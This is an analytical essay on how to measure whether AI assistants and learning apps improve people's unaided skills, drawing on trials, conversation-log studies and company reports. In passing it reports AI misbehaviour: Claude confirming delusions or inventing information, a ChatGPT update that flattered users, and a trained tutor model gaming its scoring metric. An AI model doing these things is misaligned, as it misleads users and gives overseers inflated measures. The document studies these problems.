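Athey and colleagues could predict a Californian job-training programme's effect on employment over nine years from employment in the first year and a half alone. An AI assistant's long-term effect on skill is harder to predict, because the assistant can change how much people practise after the early tests.

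Suppose a company wants to predict how well people will judge statistical claims a year after they start using its assistant. In the third week it gives them an unaided test and records what share of the problems they attempt. Older records, from people who had no AI, give this index:

predicted score after a year = 5 + 0.7 × test score + 0.1 × percentage of problems attempted

| | With the assistant | Without it |
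|---|---|---|
| Test score in the third week | 60 | 58 |
| Problems attempted | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted score after a year | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| Problems practised per month after the test | 10 | 40 |
| Actual score after a year | 50.0 | 54.6 |

The index predicts a gain of 1.4 points, but the assistant causes a loss of 4.6. Everyone in the older records later practised about 40 problems a month. If each monthly problem adds 0.2 points to the final score, practice contributed 8 points to every prediction without appearing in the formula. People with the assistant practise only 10 problems a month because they ask it about the rest, so they gain 2 points from practice instead of 8.

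College students on ALEKS spent less time on word problems after ChatGPT appeared, and Chinese pupils who used AI finished their homework faster. About 80% of those pupils seemed to be having AI do the work for them. Users who still spent as long on homework as non-users lost little on exams.

One remedy is to measure practice for a few months and add it to S. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) used students' session records to check that three groups had exchanged about the same amount of text with an AI. A company would also need to ask about practice without the AI, such as problems solved on paper or at work, and it would need older records in which some people practised much more than others. Even then, people who practise a lot may remember more because they care about the subject, so the index could overstate the effect of practice.

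The best way to check the index is to compare its predictions with the results of trials that have already run for a year or two. Shorter trials can mislead, as in Facebook's clickbait experiment, where users seemed after a month to prefer the feed that eventually made them somewhat less active. If the index had correctly predicted the long-run results of several assistants, a company would have good reason to trust it for a similar one.

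### How to run a trial for years

Companies can use a permanent holdout, a small random group of users who go without a change long after everyone else has it. Withholding a whole assistant would be difficult, but a company could keep 1% of its users on a version that gives hints before answers. To detect a difference of 0.1 SD, it would need to test about 785 people in the holdout and a much larger number of ordinary users. A trial with two equal groups would need about 1,570 people in each.

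Schools and employers can use a staggered rollout, in which classes or offices receive the assistant in a random order and those still waiting are the control group. In a course on mathematical proof, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) gave 75 students early access to an AI support system and 78 later access. Those with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On an exam without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that was not significant. The homework comparison covered only two assignments per student.

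Once everyone in a rollout has the tool, researchers can only compare people who have used it longer with people who have used it for less time. If a loss reaches its full size within six months, as it did on the Chinese monthly exams, people with two years of use would score the same as people with one, and the assistant would look harmless.

Either design needs regular tests without the assistant, perhaps every three months. To limit the practice people get from these tests, researchers could invite a different random third of each group each time and test everyone at the end.

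Several obstacles remain:

- **Dropout.** People who are struggling may stop taking the tests. Exams that everybody has to sit, such as China's entrance exams, largely avoid this, and a national study such as Estonia's might be able to use them.
- **Other AI.** At Middlebury, being allowed to use AI raised ChatGPT use by 60 percentage points and use of other AI models by only 3, as Contractor and Reyes found. But they were supervising a session of at most 35 minutes. If 80% of a control group used a rival assistant over two years, the trial would need 25 times as many people. Comparing two versions of one assistant helps, provided people don't go elsewhere when the first one gives them hints.
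- **New models.** By the end of a two-year trial, the company will probably have replaced the model several times. Researchers can enrol a new group every six months and compare the groups after equal periods of use. If later groups lose less, newer models or better habits may be the reason.

Withholding a tool also raises an ethical problem, because the control group misses out if the tool helps. The people who receive it are equally at risk if it does harm, so a trial is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the tool helps or harms. When a school can't supply everyone at once, a random order is a fair way to decide who goes first. Fan adds that students should be able to refuse without academic penalty, and that the researchers, not teachers who give grades, should control the results. A trial should set a rule in advance for ending early if one group falls clearly behind.

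### What result would be enough

For school subjects, the trial should last two school years, because the losses on the Chinese entrance exams took that long to appear in full. It could use the same four groups as the semester-long trial proposed earlier, with unaided tests after 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. The last test should cover everything taught since the start.

Suppose trials in two different subjects found that, after 24 months, students whose assistant gave answers were at least 0.2 standard deviations behind students without AI. That would be strong enough evidence for schools to stop using such assistants for practice in those subjects. If the gap was clearly wider than after one month, it would mean that losses accumulate and short trials understate them. If the gap had closed even on questions about the earliest material, it would mean that people adapt.

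To conclude that an assistant is safe, researchers should rule out a loss of more than 0.1 SD. If there is truly no difference between the groups, that takes at least 1,570 people per group at the final test.

Skilled adults need a separate trial because they are maintaining a skill rather than learning one. For colonoscopy, hospitals could introduce AI in a random order while doctors still did a randomly chosen share of procedures without it. A year might be enough, since Budzyń and colleagues' figures suggest a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. Detecting a fall that large would take about 850 unaided procedures before AI and 850 after, and considerably more to allow for differences between doctors and hospitals.

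## Can conversation logs replace tests of people?

A two-year trial needs thousands of people, while a company that runs an assistant already has records of millions of people's conversations. These logs come from ordinary use, so they include people who would never join a trial, and nobody in them is trying to impress a researcher. They can quickly show whether a new model gives more finished answers and fewer hints than the previous one. They can also reveal rare problems. If a problem occurs once in 6,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 people with one conversation each would probably miss it, but a company with 100 million conversations would have more than 16,000 cases to study.

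Conversation logs can't show what users could later do on their own. Two students who each ask for a worked solution to the same problem could leave identical logs, even if one copies the solution into their homework and the other has already solved the problem on paper and wants to check the method.

### How an AI model labels conversations

Researchers first define categories of conversation. For a study assistant, these might be asking directly for an answer, asking for an explanation, and submitting an attempt for the assistant to correct. An AI model assigns a category to each conversation in a sample, and people label the same conversations without seeing the model's choices. If the two sets of labels match well enough, the model labels the rest, and the researchers track each category's share over time.

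Simple agreement can be misleading. If 90% of conversations are direct requests, a model that gives every conversation that label will agree with people 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The lazy model gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

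Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, used an AI model to label 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students on an American university course. The five categories ranged from giving no real help to solving the task. Two of the researchers agreed on 95% of a sample of 300 replies (a kappa of 0.90), so people could tell the categories apart. On half of that sample, the model matched the agreed human labels only 75% of the time. Across the whole sample, it mislabelled 57 complete solutions as explanations and nine explanations as complete solutions. It classified 55% of all the replies as solutions and 40% as explanations, so the true share of solutions was probably higher than 55%.

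Errors like these can also create false trends. Suppose 60% of an assistant's replies are complete solutions in both January and June. If the labelling model recognises 80% of those solutions in January and 90% in June, perhaps because a new assistant sets out its solutions more clearly, the measured share will rise from 48% to 54% even though the true share is the same. Researchers need to check the labelling model against fresh human labels whenever the assistant changes.

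### What students asked Claude to do

In April 2025 Anthropic published a study of how university students use its assistant, Claude. According to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, the company began with a million conversations from people with university email addresses and kept the 574,740 about academic work. It sorted them by whether the student wanted a problem solved or something written, and whether the student asked for it directly or worked on it with Claude. About 47% were direct requests with little back-and-forth.

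Anthropic also classified the requests using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts up to creating something new. Creating accounted for 39.8% of requests and analysing for 30.2%. So students were often asking the AI to do the kind of work that universities most want them to learn.

That is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that students learned less. Anthropic couldn't tell whether a student was checking a practice exercise or completing graded homework. Direct requests aren't always worse for learning either, since immediate answers worked better than hints in the American trial of AI feedback described earlier. Students can also leave most of the thinking to Claude in a long, collaborative conversation. And the students were unusual, since 38.6% studied computer science, compared with 5.4% of American students.

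Labels for good habits have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) starts from 24 behaviours that its framework associates with using AI well, but only 11 are visible in a chat. In 9,830 conversations, people were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question Claude's reasoning when it produced something like a document or a program, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They may have trusted polished work too much, or they may have checked it outside the chat, for example by running the program, showing the document to a colleague or comparing it with what they already knew.

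Holstein, Diener and Spitzer (2025), in *From Consumption to Collaboration*, propose a score for how constructively people engage with an assistant. An AI model checks the conversation for follow-up questions, personal context and challenges to the assistant's suggestions. In a sample chat about a business idea, it rated about 71% of the interaction as constructive. It lowered the score because the user simply asked for the best pricing strategy, although a person could send that message after an hour of thinking, to compare the answer with their own. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the score.

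### Conversations that may weaken people's judgement

Logs are more informative when the possible harm happens in the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed barely relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk. Anthropic reports the rates of severe cases.

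| Risk | What a severe case looks like | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each risk were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software.

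These are risks because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did next. About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, someone appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. The true numbers are probably higher, since most people wouldn't come back to report a regret.

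Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or judgement. But people who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. This is a serious problem with relying on users' ratings alone.

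Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They also increased within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people leaving ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have complained about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

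The labels are good enough to show that such conversations exist and roughly where they occur, but the exact rates are less certain. More than 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Small errors also have a large effect on the rates of rare categories. The model found severe distortion of beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, so if it wrongly marked one conversation in 2,600, half of those cases would be false. One category, meant for users who treated Claude as an authority, also included people who had told Claude to call them "Master".

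Sharma and colleagues didn't design their study to detect lost skills. They count a lost skill as a harm only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars wouldn't count for someone with GPS. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone was becoming more dependent over several months.

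### The missing link to what people can do later

Fan found no study of general-purpose assistants that links people's conversations to their own later unaided results at any meaningful scale. Companies have the conversations and researchers have the test scores, but they rarely have both for the same people.

Without test scores, a company can't tell an expert from a beginner who makes the same request. An experienced programmer who asks for a sorting function can judge the result and loses little by not writing it, while a beginner may miss the practice and be unable to spot a mistake. Logs also contain more conversations from people who are already skilled. Across 670 American occupations, Fan found much more AI use in those that usually require a degree than in those that require little preparation. If those users get more done, a company could easily credit AI with abilities they mostly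 already had.

When a pupil solves 3x + 5 = 20, tutoring software can record whether they subtracted 5 and divided by 3 correctly, and whether they needed a hint for either step. The software has the right answer, so every step without a hint is a small test of unaided skill. Researchers have used such records to work out which kinds of tutoring conversation go with faster learning, and one platform has hosted an estimated 147 studies. A general assistant's logs, by contrast, usually contain only the part of the work that the person chose to bring to it.

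To fill the gap, Fan would give students a baseline test and then collect their conversations from ordinary coursework. An AI model would label each exchange by topic and by who did each part of the work: planning, producing, monitoring, checking and correcting. The students would then take unaided tests on the same topics, some immediately and some later, including some new kinds of problems. Researchers could see, for example, whether a student who let the assistant produce the solutions in probability but not in algebra later did worse in probability.

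That wouldn't show cause and effect, because students might delegate the topics they already found hardest. Fan would therefore combine it with the experiment described earlier, which randomly varies the kind of help. Before concluding that delegation does harm, Fan would want to see lower scores among people who delegate more, at several institutions and after allowing for differences between students. The experiment would also have to show harm.

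Fan's pilot shows why the labels need checking first. Fan tried to classify job tasks by the type of thinking they require, using only the first verb in each description. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.80) but much less with the verb method (0.49).

### Two attempts to predict unaided results

Lee and colleagues could test the link on a small scale because the students in their data also took three exams without AI. Students' earlier results and the kinds of message they had sent accounted for 12% to 30% of the variation in each exam's scores. Adding the average level of help each student had received accounted for only one or two percentage points more, which could easily have been chance.

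The level of help may still matter, because more than 95% of the replies were explanations or solutions, so hardly any students had mostly received hints. But the result shows that a label can be of little use for predicting what students learn, even when it seems closely related to learning and people agree on how to apply it.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had more success with board games in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. They first had 139 people play the end of one Connect Four game with a chatbot and the end of another without it. They then looked for differences between people who did well without the chatbot and people who did badly. Those who did well had more often explained their own thinking to the chatbot.

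The researchers then tested that behaviour, along with asking for the next move, in Othello, a game won by the player with more of the 64 discs at the end. First, 111 people played one puzzle with the chatbot, which knew the best move and would reveal it on request. They then played two similar puzzles alone. Another 100 people had no chatbot for any puzzle. The table shows how each behaviour correlated with people's scores.

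| Share of messages in which people... | Score with the chatbot | Score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explained their own thinking | −0.05 (no clear link) | +0.36 |
| Asked for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

People with the chatbot averaged 27.3 discs at the end of the first puzzle, compared with 21.5 for people without it. When everyone played alone, the difference was a quarter of a disc, which could easily have been chance.

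Among the 97 people who finished every puzzle with time to spare, those who scored higher with the chatbot tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.307). By the researchers' cut-offs for success, 11 of the 29 people who succeeded with the chatbot also succeeded alone (38%), compared with 45 of the 68 who did not succeed with it (66%). A company that judged these people's ability by their results with the chatbot would have ranked some weaker solvers above stronger ones.

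Asking people for their impressions wouldn't have corrected the mistake. After playing alone, those who had used the chatbot rated their success at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.51 for those who never had it, although the two groups had played about equally well. One participant who tied for the best unaided score had called the chatbot unhelpful because it kept telling them to think about their opponent's options.

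These results are promising for logs, but a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how people ranked, so it is a poor guide to any one user's skill. Explaining one's thinking, the more useful behaviour, was also harder to label. The AI models' labels had a kappa of 0.62 with a person's, compared with 0.94 for requests for a move. People who explain their thinking may also be more attentive players. Li and colleagues allowed for people's first unaided move and their self-rated skill, but those measures barely predicted how well anyone played. They also tested people on similar puzzles straight after they used the chatbot, so nobody knows whether the same behaviours predict skill a month later.

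### Benchmarks that score the assistant

A company can also evaluate an assistant without involving users. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses AI models to write messages from imaginary users and to grade assistants' replies on six behaviours meant to support people's control over their own lives. It found low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, so a single overall score would have hidden this weakness.

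Benchmarks for AI tutors work in a similar way. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) explains that three of them (MathDial, MathTutorBench and EduBench) reward tutors for responding to a student's particular difficulty and asking guiding questions. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and a company can run them before release. They are a sensible way to check whether a tutor gives away answers against its designers' instructions.

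A tutor can ask a excellent question and the student can reply "just tell me", so *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* adds a measure of whether students engage with the tutor's help or bypass it. This is an improvement, but a student can engage with the help and still forget what they learned by the following week. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns against treating a person's rating, an AI model's rating, a simulated student's next reply and a real student's delayed test as interchangeable evidence. A simulated student's reply is especially weak evidence because the AI model playing a confused student may already know the mathematics.

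Benchmarks also depend on a theory of teaching, which may be wrong. In the trial where immediate answers taught students more than hints did, a benchmark that rewarded hints would probably have given the worse method a higher score.

### Training a tutor to score well

The risk grows when a company trains a model to raise its score, another case of Goodhart's law. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, show how this can happen. They gave an AI tutor descriptions of learners and asked it to plan five activities for each. For every activity, the tutor made five choices, such as how difficult the content should be and how much support to give. They scored each choice from −1 to +1 by how well it suited the learner, then averaged the 25 scores for each learner.

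The measure used the same description of the learner throughout, so it did not account for anything the learner learned along the way. Suppose that, for a beginner, close guidance scores 1 and light coaching scores 0.2. A teacher who guides the beginner closely for three activities and then coaches lightly for two scores (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.2) / 5, or 0.68. Guiding closely in all five activities would score 1, even though the beginner would never get to work independently.

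Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz trained a model to improve on the tutor's lowest-scoring plans, and the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which were which, and their average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choices in every activity. Each step looked suitable for the learner, so an automated check of the steps would have shown a large improvement. No students used the plans, so we don't know whether they would have learned less.

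A company could make the same mistake with logs. Suppose it learns that people who explain their thinking do better later, so it trains its assistant to get more people to explain theirs. The assistant might start asking "What do you think?" before every answer, and users might type a few words to get past the question. The share of messages containing an explanation would rise, but people might be thinking no harder than before.

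### What would make logs trustworthy

To confirm that the labels are accurate, researchers have to check them against human labels in each language and for each version of the assistant, with extra checks on rare categories. Fan adds that labels should vary among people who use the same version. If everyone with a hint-giving assistant gets the label "does their own work", the label describes the assistant rather than the user.

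The labels then have to predict how a new group of people will score on a later test taken without the assistant, and predict it better than their baseline test scores and total use do. Inaccurate labels make this relationship harder to detect. If the true correlation between delegating work and later skill is −0.30 and the labels have a reliability of 0.6, researchers will see a correlation of about −0.23 and need about two-thirds more people to detect it.

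Even a label that predicts skill well could mislead a company trying to improve its product. Attentive people may both explain their thinking and learn more, so getting users to explain more might not help them learn. The company would need to test several changes to the assistant, each in a randomized trial, and compare how they affect the log measure with how they affect scores on tests taken without the assistant. If five changes all reduced direct requests but only two raised later test scores, fewer direct requests would be a poor target.

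If the log measure and the test scores usually moved together, the company could rely on logs for most decisions and test far fewer people. It would still need some tests, because new models and new habits could break the connection. It might label everyone's conversations and, every three months, invite 2,000 randomly chosen volunteers to take a supervised test. If the log measure kept improving while the test scores stayed flat or fell, the company should stop training the assistant on that measure.

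## What happened when learning products measured learning

A company that measures both learning and use may find that a change to its product improves one and harms the other, and its income usually depends on use. Businesses that sell brain games, language lessons and mathematics practice faced this problem long before chatbots. They advertise learning, so they have more reason than most companies to measure it.

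### Brain training

Lumos Labs launched Lumosity, a collection of short games adapted from psychologists' tests of memory, attention and reasoning, in 2007. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company claimed that playing for 10 to 15 minutes, three or four times a week, would help people at school, at work and in sport. It also claimed that the games delayed age-related mental decline and protected against dementia. Subscriptions cost from $14.95 for a month to $299.95 for life.

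Lumosity showed users their progress as a brain "fitness" level, which rose as they got better at its games (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016, *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*). But people get better at almost any game they play repeatedly, so the level would have risen even if nothing else had improved.

*Putting brain training to the test* (Owen et al., 2010) examined whether online brain training improves anything beyond the practised tasks, using data from 11,430 adults over six weeks. Some practised reasoning and planning, others practised a wider mix that included memory and attention, and a control group used the web to answer obscure questions. The trained groups improved at every task they practised, but showed no detectable improvement at other tasks, even closely related ones. People whose training included memory games could remember 0.03 more digits than before, while the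 control group gained 0.2 digits. At the memory-trained group's rate, gaining one extra digit would take almost four years.

Six weeks of light practice may be too little to test brain training fairly. Lumos Labs, the company behind Lumosity, ran a longer trial, described in *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training* (Hardy, Nelson and colleagues, 2015). The company randomly assigned 9,919 people to Lumosity or crossword puzzles and asked them to practise five times a week for ten weeks. Among the 4,715 people in the analysis, the Lumosity group improved by 0.26 SD more than the crossword group on a set of seven tests.

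Few consumer products have been through a randomized trial that large, but the result is weak evidence about everyday thinking. Several of the tests closely resembled the games. In one game, players remember a sequence of a frog's jumps, and two of the tests also involved remembering sequences. Simons and colleagues add that the participants already had free Lumosity accounts, so they probably expected the games to work better than crosswords. More people dropped out of the crossword group (53%) than the Lumosity group (47%). Lumos Labs paid for the trial and employed five of its seven authors.

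In a smaller trial, *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, 103 older adults used a commercial brain-training app or did another activity for three months. The app's users got better at its tasks but showed no transfer to other tasks. But with about 50 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed an effect as small as 0.26 SD. Simons and colleagues' review of the studies that brain-training companies cite is more informative. It found extensive evidence that people improve at the tasks they train on, less evidence that they improve at similar tasks, and little evidence that they improve at very different ones or in daily life.

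In January 2016 Lumos Labs agreed to pay $2 million to settle the FTC's charges of deceptive advertising. The order included a $50 million judgment, most of which the FTC suspended because of the company's finances. It also required Lumos Labs to have randomized, controlled trials before claiming benefits at school or work. The company kept selling its games and adding features. Its chief executive told Fortune (2016) that the FTC had objected to the advertising language and never to the quality of the product. The order did restrict what Lumos Labs could claim, so the company could comply by claiming less, without making games that taught more.

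### Duolingo's studies and its daily users

Duolingo, the language-learning app, can measure learning more convincingly because standard language exams already exist. The company has published many studies and says they show that the app "really works".

*Finishing half of B1 on Duolingo comparable to five university semesters* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the reading and listening of 340 adults who had completed seven units of Spanish or French. (B1 is the lower intermediate level on a common European scale.) The learners had started with little or no knowledge of the language and had used no other learning tool, so classes elsewhere can't explain their scores. But the sample left out everyone who quit before finishing the seventh unit. The learners may also have been keener than university students, some of whom study a language only because their degree requires it.

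In *The Effectiveness of Duolingo English Courses in Developing Reading and Listening Proficiency*, Jiang, Peters and colleagues also tested only people who had got far enough in the course. All 245 had completed the basic English material. Neither study shows what a typical new user learns. If 50 of every 1,000 new users got that far, even excellent scores would describe only those 50.

*The effectiveness of Duolingo in developing receptive and productive language knowledge* (Smith, Jiang and Peters, 2024) assessed 48 people learning Spanish over three months, testing speaking and pronunciation as well as reading. Two of the three authors worked for Duolingo. The University of Sheffield's *The power of language apps in a multilingual world* reports that learning by app can outperform classroom teaching, based on a study of 221 app learners and 116 classroom learners. A university researcher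 led that study with a grant from Duolingo, so it was more independent than a company's test of its own product.

In another study, Duolingo looked at learners who had finished Unit 5, and so had completed all the A1 and A2 lessons. About half of them could speak at level A2, which means talking comfortably about everyday topics in complete sentences. The company presented this as great news, but it also means that about half spoke below the level of the lessons they had finished.

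Duolingo mostly relies on usage figures from week to week. *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the company runs hundreds of A/B tests a week, which have mainly improved user retention. Daily users reached 64.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 29% in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). The company also set aside $11.4 million for a staff bonus tied to growth in daily users. Its app counts each learner's streak, the number of days in a row they have done a lesson. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026) reports that management partly credited a one-time "Streak Revival" campaign for the previous quarter's growth. A streak records attendance, and a learner can keep one going with a short, easy lesson each day.

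Early in 2026 Duolingo told shareholders that its daily users were growing more slowly, partly because it had focused more on making money, and that it would now prioritise "teaching better and user growth". By August it was forecasting lower revenue than investors expected, as Sriram (2026) reports in *Duolingo’s soft quarterly revenue outlook overshadows stronger user growth forecast*. This shows that a listed company can put a longer-term goal ahead of the next quarter's revenue. But when its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told investors in November that the plan was working, his evidence was faster user growth. Better teaching might attract users, but so might the company's partnerships with two video games, which rewarded players for returning to Duolingo on several days.

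Speaking practice comes closest to a case where learning results shaped the product. In a letter to shareholders, Duolingo (2026) called it historically the biggest gap for learners, which fits the earlier test results. The company has since moved Video Call, a feature for practising conversation with an AI character, into a cheaper subscription that about ten times as many people have. Kittredge, in *Duolingo Study Shows Video Calls Improve Language Learners' Speaking Skills*, reports that the feature helps people speak better. But the cost of a call had already fallen from about 30 cents to less than one cent, and Duolingo said its A/B tests showed that the move was good for revenue, so the company didn't have to choose between learning and income.

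### The 5 percent problem

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons and exercises, published a study of its mathematics practice in 99 American school districts in 2022. Pupils who used it as recommended, for at least 30 minutes a week, gained 0.26 SD. Laurence Holt pointed out in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) that only 4.7% of the pupils had used it that much. Studies of three rival programs, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, had reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD for pupils who followed the recommendations. Those pupils were also roughly 5% of the total, according to *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024).

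The average effect on all pupils depends on what happened to the other 95%, and on how much of the 0.26 SD the program caused:

average effect = 0.047 × gain of recommended users + 0.953 × gain of everyone else

| Assumption | Average effect on all pupils |
|---|---|
| Recommended users gain 0.26 SD, others gain nothing | 0.012 SD |
| As above, but half the 0.26 SD comes from those pupils' greater motivation | 0.006 SD |
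| Recommended users gain 0.26 SD, others gain 0.03 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Every pupil uses the program as recommended and gains 0.26 SD | 0.26 SD |

In a year group of 1,000, a gain of 0.26 SD would move a pupil in the middle up about 100 places, and a gain of 0.012 SD would move them up about five. A school could therefore buy a program that works well for the pupils who use it heavily and see no change in its overall results.

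Motivated pupils probably practise more, but Holt cites a Harvard study of DreamBox which found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on pupils' preferences. The software can also put pupils off. In one classroom, few pupils watched a program's video explanations because it counted watching them as taking a hint and deducted points.

An experiment with teachers gives better evidence that the problem is partly solvable. *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* (Oreopoulos et al., 2024) tested weekly coaching for teachers on using Khan Academy in class. Mathematics scores rose on average among all pupils whose teachers were offered coaching, and the gains were concentrated in classes that practised more. The experiment tested the software and coaching together, so a school that buys only the software shouldn't expect the same result.

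American rules for some federal school funding require evidence from at least 300 pupils, but Holt notes that they set no minimum share of all pupils. A company could therefore meet the requirement with the keenest 300 of 6,000 pupils, or 5%. One Texas programme goes further and gives grants only to districts with a plan for getting pupils to use the software properly and for tracking whether they do. That should increase practice, though it still rewards use rather than learning.

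### Completion rates in online courses

When Harvard, MIT and other universities opened free online courses to the public in the early 2010s, people often judged the courses by how many students finished. *HarvardX and MITx* (Ho et al., 2014) examined the first year's 841,687 registrations, of which 43,196, or about 5%, led to a certificate. But 35% of the registrants had never opened the course material, and almost 36,000 had explored at least half of it without earning a certificate.

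Signing up for a MOOC was free, and many people never planned to finish. In *MOOC Completion and Retention in the Context of Student Intent* (2014), Justin Reich used surveys to identify those who did. About 22% of the people who intended to complete a course earned a certificate, compared with 6% of those who intended to browse. Low completion rates therefore partly reflected what people wanted, but most of those who wanted to finish still didn't.

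A completion rate also leaves out what people knew at the start. It counts an engineer who finishes an introductory physics course without learning anything, but not a beginner who learns a lot and leaves halfway through. Colvin and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in an Introductory Physics MOOC*, tested students of an MIT course at the beginning and the end. Those who began with little physics improved about as much as those who began with more. The result applies only to people who stayed long enough to take both tests, but the study shows that a free course could measure learning at little extra cost.

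Universities and course companies instead turned increasingly to students who would pay. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) reports that in 2017–18 about 3% of all participants completed Harvard's and MIT's courses, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a verified certificate. A provider could have advertised the higher figure without improving its lessons, because paid certificates attract people who are determined to finish.

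### Why the companies' results look so good

Most of the favourable results above come from people who kept using the products. Lumosity's trial lost about half its participants, Duolingo tested people who had completed its units, and the mathematics companies reported on pupils who practised as recommended. Intention-to-treat results, which count the people who quit, would avoid this problem.

Testing people only while they are using a product, or just after they stop, also has the weakness that it can't show whether gains last. Simons and colleagues describe a trial of Cogmed, a memory-training program, in which children with poor working memory improved on two memory tasks straight after training. A year later, they were still better at repeating digits backwards, a task much like their training, but the gain on the other task had disappeared.

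Companies often run these studies themselves because few others have the data or the money. Their results can still be true, and the Lumosity trial was larger than most academic ones. But a company can choose which comparison to make and which results to publicise. It can also make independent research easier or harder. Cogmed used to give researchers a version of its program that stayed easy, so they could compare the real training with something that looked similar. By 2015 it was phasing out support for that version.

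### Learning needs use, but use can grow without it

Companies have a good reply to complaints about usage figures, which is that people can't learn Spanish from an app they no longer use, however well it teaches. Holt quotes the learning researcher Ken Koedinger, who says there is solid evidence that the amount of practice directly affects learning. Korbey (2025) reports that pupils need practice to become proficient in mathematics and that, according to teachers, most don't get enough time for it.

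So continued use is necessary, but more use doesn't always mean more learning. Research on desirable difficulties suggests that harder exercises may teach more while making people less inclined to come back. Suppose 1,000 people start a language course, and those who quit within six months gain an average of 4 points on an unaided test. The company tries two sets of harder exercises.

| Exercises | Still practising after six months | Average gain of those people | Average gain of all 1,000 |
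|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 500 | 20 | 12 |
| Harder, and a few more people quit | 450 | 24 | 13 |
| Much harder, and many more people quit | 300 | 24 | 10 |

Testing everyone who started leads to a better decision, which is to adopt the first new set and reject the second. A company that looked only at use would reject both, and one that tested only the people who stayed would accept both. The companies' reply is therefore a good reason to include people who quit in the learning measure, which then takes account of engagement.

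### What would show that learning changed a decision

The most convincing evidence of whether a company puts learning or use first would be a decision in which the two conflicted. An improvement that raises both, as speaking practice may have done for Duolingo, doesn't show which has priority. A company might, for example, keep a new exercise after publishing an A/B test in which the exercise reduced daily users by 1% but raised scores on a test three months later. It might also withdraw a popular game because its players had learned less. A company could make a few such decisions for show, so ideally it would commit in advance to a rule for weighing the two results and publish every test the rule applied to.

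Duolingo has enough users to run such tests. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD takes about 12,600 test scores, so if one person in ten took the later test, the company would have to enrol about 126,000 people, or 0.2% of its daily users. A response rate that low could bias the result, so Duolingo might offer a free month's subscription to anyone who takes the test, including people who have stopped using the app. Each test would take months, so the company couldn't do this for hundreds of A/B tests a week, but it could test the largest changes and check whether its quick measures had correctly predicted whether learning improved.

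Pay would also be evidence. Duolingo's bonus gives its staff a shared reason to increase daily use, and an equal bonus based on the test scores of randomly chosen new learners would give them a reason to improve teaching. Schools could go further because they buy software for their pupils. The head of an education foundation suggested to Holt that schools pay only for growth in pupils' achievement. Under a fair contract, schools would pay for growth beyond that of a randomly chosen comparison group, count every pupil with access to the software, and use an exam the software company hadn't written.

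## What AI developers report

Companies that make general AI assistants have also started to make promises about learning and thinking. Some now run trials to test those promises, though they also publish many figures that measure only how much people use the products.

### What the companies say they want

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help people use their attention well rather than hold it. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI planned to change how it handles big personal decisions, so that someone who asked whether to leave their boyfriend would get questions and pros and cons instead of a verdict. After an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI was also working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT is useful over the long term.

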